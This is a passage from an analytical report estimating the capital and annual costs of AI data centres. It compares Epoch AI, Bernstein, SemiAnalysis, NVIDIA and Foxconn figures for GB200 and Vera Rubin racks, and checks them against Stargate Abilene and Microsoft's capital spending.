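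The rack's 72 GPUs hold 20,736 gigabytes of HBM, worth about $344,000 at $16.60 per gigabyte. Moving that sum from the memory item to the accelerators changes the result as follows:

| Where the estimate counts HBM | Accelerator cost | Accelerators' share of rack | Rack price ÷ accelerator cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the GPU price | $3.96 million | 51% | 1.97 |
| In the memory item, at $16.60 per gigabyte | $4.30 million | 55% | 1.81 |
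| In the memory item, at $16.60 plus a 60% gross margin | $4.82 million | 62% | 1.62 |

The last row nearly matches Epoch AI's 1.64, so whether that old factor still works depends on which reading of HBM is correct, and under the more likely one it doesn't.

#### From the rack to the cluster

The price of the rack is uncertain. Tom's Hardware had heard a figure of about $7 million in March 2026, before the estimates of $7.8 million and $9.1 million. The price can't be worked out from NVIDIA's accounts because, as *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points out, the company has disclosed neither the number of Rubin racks it has shipped nor their average price.

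An analyst can't safely multiply the Rubin rack price by 1.26, the GB200's ratio of cluster cost to rack price, because expensive memory raises the price of the rack but not the price of the switches outside it. If the extras cost $800,000 per rack, as they did for the GB200, a Rubin cluster would cost $8.6 million per rack and the ratio would be only 1.10. But Rubin GPUs have much faster network connections, so the extras may cost more. Doubling them to $1.6 million would bring the total to $9.4 million per rack and the ratio to 1.21. These totals are about 2.2 to 2.4 times the $3.96 million cost of the GPUs.

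Chu and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave a somewhat lower figure in February 2026. They put the capital cost of a Rubin GPU at $3.28 per hour over four years for a hyperscaler that buys its switches from the network company Arista. Over 35,040 hours, that comes to about $115,000 per GPU, or $8.3 million per rack. The purchase price would be lower still if the hourly rate includes interest. They assumed that NVIDIA's processor memory would cost $6.77 per gigabyte and expected to raise their server cost estimates as memory prices rose.

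SemiAnalysis's later *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives an hourly total cost of ownership of $3.57 for a Rubin GPU, $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. These figures cover more than hardware, so an analyst can't convert them into a hardware price in the same way.

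## Adding the building, power and cooling

The cost of a data centre's building, power equipment and cooling depends mainly on how much electricity the site must handle, so analysts usually estimate it per megawatt or gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Epoch AI puts the cost of a whole site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the facility, land and utility works.

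### How Epoch AI gets to $38 billion

Epoch AI estimates the hardware cost by assuming a site full of GB200 NVL72 racks, working out how many the IT power can support, and multiplying by SemiAnalysis's prices. At the all-in price of $3.9 million per rack, $26 billion buys about 6,670 racks, which leaves 150 kilowatts of IT power for each. A rack draws only about 120 kilowatts, or 137 with the 14% that Epoch AI adds for switches and management computers outside it, so Epoch AI seems to assume a rack that draws somewhat more. At 137 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt would support about 7,310 racks, and the hardware would cost $28.5 billion.

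Epoch AI counts the whole $800,000 for equipment outside each rack as networking. This doesn't affect the total, but the model's networking cost, about $5.3 billion per gigawatt, therefore also includes shared storage and other items.

Epoch AI takes construction costs from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. It averages the figures for the major US markets, weighted by megawatts, and includes a premium of 7–10% for liquid cooling. It then adds the cost of substations, fibre-optic cable to other sites, and land. It estimates how much land is needed from the ratio of acres to megawatts at 18 large data centres. Epoch AI assumes that all electricity comes from the grid. A developer who builds a gas plant on site, perhaps to avoid waiting for a grid connection, will probably pay more.

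Other estimates of the facility cost are similar. CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) gives about $12 million per megawatt for a hyperscale data centre, the same as Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts US construction at about $4 billion for 400 megawatts, or $10 million per megawatt. If either figure is per megawatt of facility power, the cost per megawatt of IT power would be perhaps 30% higher.

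Epoch AI estimates that the whole site typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. This is less than the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power because facility power also includes cooling and losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners, which gives about $32 billion and $27 billion per gigawatt of facility power, respectively.

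### Did the cost fall from $44 billion?

The estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) was $44 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that costs have since fallen by 14%. But that figure was per gigawatt of *server* power, which Epoch AI defines as the power for GPUs and everything else inside the servers. IT power is 1.14 times as large. Dividing the old figures by 1.14 converts them to the current unit:

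| | November 2025, per GW of server power | Same figure per GW of IT power | Current, per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $30 billion | $26.3 billion | $26 billion |
| Facility and other costs | $14 billion | $12.3 billion | $12 billion |
| Total | $44 billion | $38.6 billion | $38 billion |

The remaining $0.6 billion is small enough to be rounding, so the apparent fall is almost entirely a change of unit. The cost per gigawatt of facility power, whose unit did not change, went from $29 billion in the November 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI (2025) to about $30 billion now. A real fall of 14% would have taken it to about $25 billion.

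Epoch AI's model of annual costs also uses the number 1.14, but as the average PUE, the ratio of the whole site's energy use to that of its computing equipment. The two ratios are equal only by coincidence.

### Bernstein's breakdown

Epoch AI's model doesn't separate the GPUs from the rest of the rack, so calculating a chip-cost multiplier requires another source, such as Bernstein's estimate. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that estimate as $35 billion per gigawatt, or $5.9 million per GB200 rack, of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is physical infrastructure. The dollar amounts below come from applying Bernstein's percentages to the $5.9 million.

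| Item | Share of site cost | Cost per rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $2.30 million |
| Networking | 13% | $0.77 million |
| CPUs | 3% | $0.18 million |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.06–0.09 million |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | close to 33% | about $1.9 million |
| Everything else | about 10% | about $0.6 million |

The cluster hardware costs about 1.5 times as much as the GPUs alone ($3.4 million ÷ $2.30 million), well below the multiplier of 2.02 that Epoch AI's older factors give at list price. The whole site costs about 2.6 times as much as the GPUs (1 ÷ 0.39). The percentages imply about $32,000 per GPU.

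The largest mechanical and electrical costs are generators and turbines (about 6% of the site's cost), transformers (5%), the batteries and electronics that bridge short power cuts (4%), and cooling (about 4%). Bernstein also expects the value of power components inside the rack to rise seven- or eightfold with the move to 800-volt designs by 2027. If those parts replace equipment in the building, some of the facility cost will move into the price of the server.

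Epoch AI's total is higher than Bernstein's per gigawatt but slightly lower per rack. Dividing $38 billion by 6,670 racks gives $5.7 million per rack, of which $3.9 million is hardware and $1.8 million is the facility. The two totals per rack are within 4% of each other, partly because Bernstein's estimate is $0.5 million lower for hardware but $0.7 million higher for infrastructure. Turbines may explain some of the infrastructure difference, since Epoch AI leaves out on-site power.

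Bernstein's estimate is higher per rack but lower per gigawatt because it assumes each gigawatt powers fewer racks. At $5.9 million per rack, its $35 billion per gigawatt pays for about 5,930 racks, or 169 kilowatts per rack compared with Epoch AI's 150. Bernstein's gigawatt may therefore include some of the power for cooling. Cost per rack is the better comparison because it doesn't depend on what the gigawatt covers.

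Bernstein's multipliers apply to GPUs sold at NVIDIA's gross margin of about 70%. Bernstein also considered custom AI chips, whose suppliers earn about 50%, and found that the same budget would then pay for nearly 19% more racks. A chip that costs 30 cents to make sells for $1.00 at a 70% margin and for 60 cents at a 50% margin. If the original site cost 100, the cost of its chips falls from 39 to 23.4 and the total falls to 84.4. The multiplier for the whole site rises to 3.6 because the buildings and other equipment cost as much as before. Using 2.6 for a site full of cheaper chips would underestimate its cost by more than a quarter.

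### NVIDIA's $50 billion to $60 billion

NVIDIA gave a much higher figure, $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, on an earnings call in August 2025. Bernstein says NVIDIA was probably "looking ahead to future GPU cycles", when racks and gigawatts will cost more. Bernstein supports its own estimate with comments from the chip companies Broadcom and AMD, which put their potential sales at roughly $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. GPUs, CPUs and networking together come to about $19 billion in Bernstein's breakdown. The same share of a $55 billion site would be $30 billion, which is above that range.

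Different definitions of a gigawatt can't explain the whole gap. Even if Bernstein's $35 billion were per gigawatt of facility power and NVIDIA's figure were per gigawatt of IT power, converting at a typical ratio of 1.3 would raise Bernstein's estimate to only about $45 billion.

A later estimate fits Bernstein's explanation better. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity to cost up to $47 billion. That would include up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion. So costs per gigawatt do seem to rise with the newer chips, although Foxconn's maximum is still below the bottom of NVIDIA's range.

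The other $14.6 billion, which may include the network between racks, is 31% of Foxconn's total, almost the same as the facility's 32% share in Epoch AI's model. A Rubin rack costs far more than a GB200 rack, but it also uses much more power (about 281 kilowatts if 3,557 racks fill a gigawatt), so the facility cost per rack rises too. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, whatever its hardware or opening date, because the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. Judging by Foxconn's total, Epoch AI's $38 billion could be 19% too low for a Rubin site.

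### Why the facility matters less each year

Buildings last much longer than servers, so the facility makes up a smaller share of annual cost than of the money needed up front. To compare the two, Epoch AI turns each purchase into a level annual payment that covers both the loss of value and the return that investors require:

$$\text{annual charge} = \text{purchase price} \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

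Here *r* is the required return and *n* is the life in years. Epoch AI's fractions are 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for facilities. At a 9% return, these would correspond to lives of about five and a half years and about 14 years, respectively.

| | Up-front cost | Share | Annual charge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26 billion | 68% | $6.2 billion | 80% |
| Facility | $12 billion | 32% | $1.6 billion | 20% |
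| Total | $38 billion | 100% | $7.8 billion | 100% |

These annual charges are slightly simplified because Epoch AI treats land separately. Land doesn't wear out, so Epoch AI counts only the return that the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere.

Hardware accounts for 68% of a site's up-front cost and 80% of its annual charge. Dividing $26 billion of hardware by the 80% share to estimate the up-front cost would give $32.5 billion, which is 14% too low.

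Operating costs bring Epoch AI's total to $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt. Most of those costs are electricity, at about $0.6 billion. Bernstein's electricity estimate is higher, at $1.3 billion, because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a gigawatt of demand all year round, whereas Epoch AI assumes 8.34 cents and has the computing equipment running at 71% of capacity on average. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model put the annual total at $10.8 million per megawatt, compared with $8.5 million now. Since that version, Epoch AI has replaced H100 servers with GB200 racks, enlarged the site from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt and updated several prices.

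The lifetime of the hardware affects the annual cost far more than the price of electricity does. If servers last three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, and the facility's $1.6 billion would be 12% of it. If they last seven years, the annual cost falls to about $7 billion, and the facility's share would be 22%. The up-front cost is $38 billion in both cases.

### Checking against actual spending

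OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a useful test of the facility's share of total cost because different companies pay for the facility and the computing equipment. The developer Crusoe provides the buildings, substations, gas generators and cooling, reportedly worth $15 billion. Oracle provides the servers and networks. The plan is for about 400,000 GPUs, or roughly 5,560 GB200 racks, which would cost $21.7 billion at SemiAnalysis's all-in price. The facility would then be 41% of a total of about $37 billion, close to the 42% in Bernstein's breakdown and well above Epoch AI's 32%.

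The power estimates are consistent with the number of GPUs. Epoch AI estimated 147 megawatts of facility power for each of the eight buildings, or 1,176 in total. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 840 megawatts of IT power, enough for 5,600 racks at 150 kilowatts each. But at Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the facility would cost $10.1 billion, a third less than Crusoe's $15 billion. The gas generators probably explain part of the gap, since the model assumes grid power. Crusoe's figure may also include financing costs and the developer's profit. The power estimate is uncertain too. At 190 megawatts per building, the highest estimate Epoch AI considered, the model would give $13 billion.

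Abilene also shows why spending in a single quarter can differ from the split for a finished site. Builders have to pay for land and construction before the racks arrive. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, only the first two buildings were operating, and the expected opening of the seventh and eighth had slipped from July to November. A company with many unfinished sites will seem to spend an unusually large share on buildings, then an unusually small share when it fills them with racks.

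Microsoft divides its capital spending into short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and long-lived assets such as data centre sites, and the split between them can move a lot. Short-lived assets made up roughly half of the $34.9 billion it spent in the quarter to September 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025) and about two thirds of the $41 billion it spent in the quarter to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The latest figure is about three quarters of $45.2 billion, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

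The hardware shares from Bernstein (58%) and Epoch AI (68%) both fall inside Microsoft's range, but so would many other estimates. Microsoft's short-lived assets include non-AI cloud servers, as well as replacements for old servers and network equipment. Spending on them also reflects the higher memory and storage prices of 2026. The latest total fell short of Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion because some capacity from other companies arrived late. If the missing $5 billion or so had all been for long-lived assets, the short-lived share would have been about 68%.

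An accounting change also raises the short-lived share. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capital spending when the lease begins, but leaves out operating leases. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's life. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, so a 15-year lease now covers 60% of a building's life instead of all of it. More of its future data centre leases will therefore count as operating leases and be left out of capital spending, even though the buildings are the same.

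Alphabet spent more than Microsoft in the quarter to September 2026, a record $51.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Without a breakdown, this total can't be used to test either model. Applying Epoch AI's 68% to it would give $35 billion for servers and networks, but this assumes Alphabet bought only complete AI data centres that quarter.
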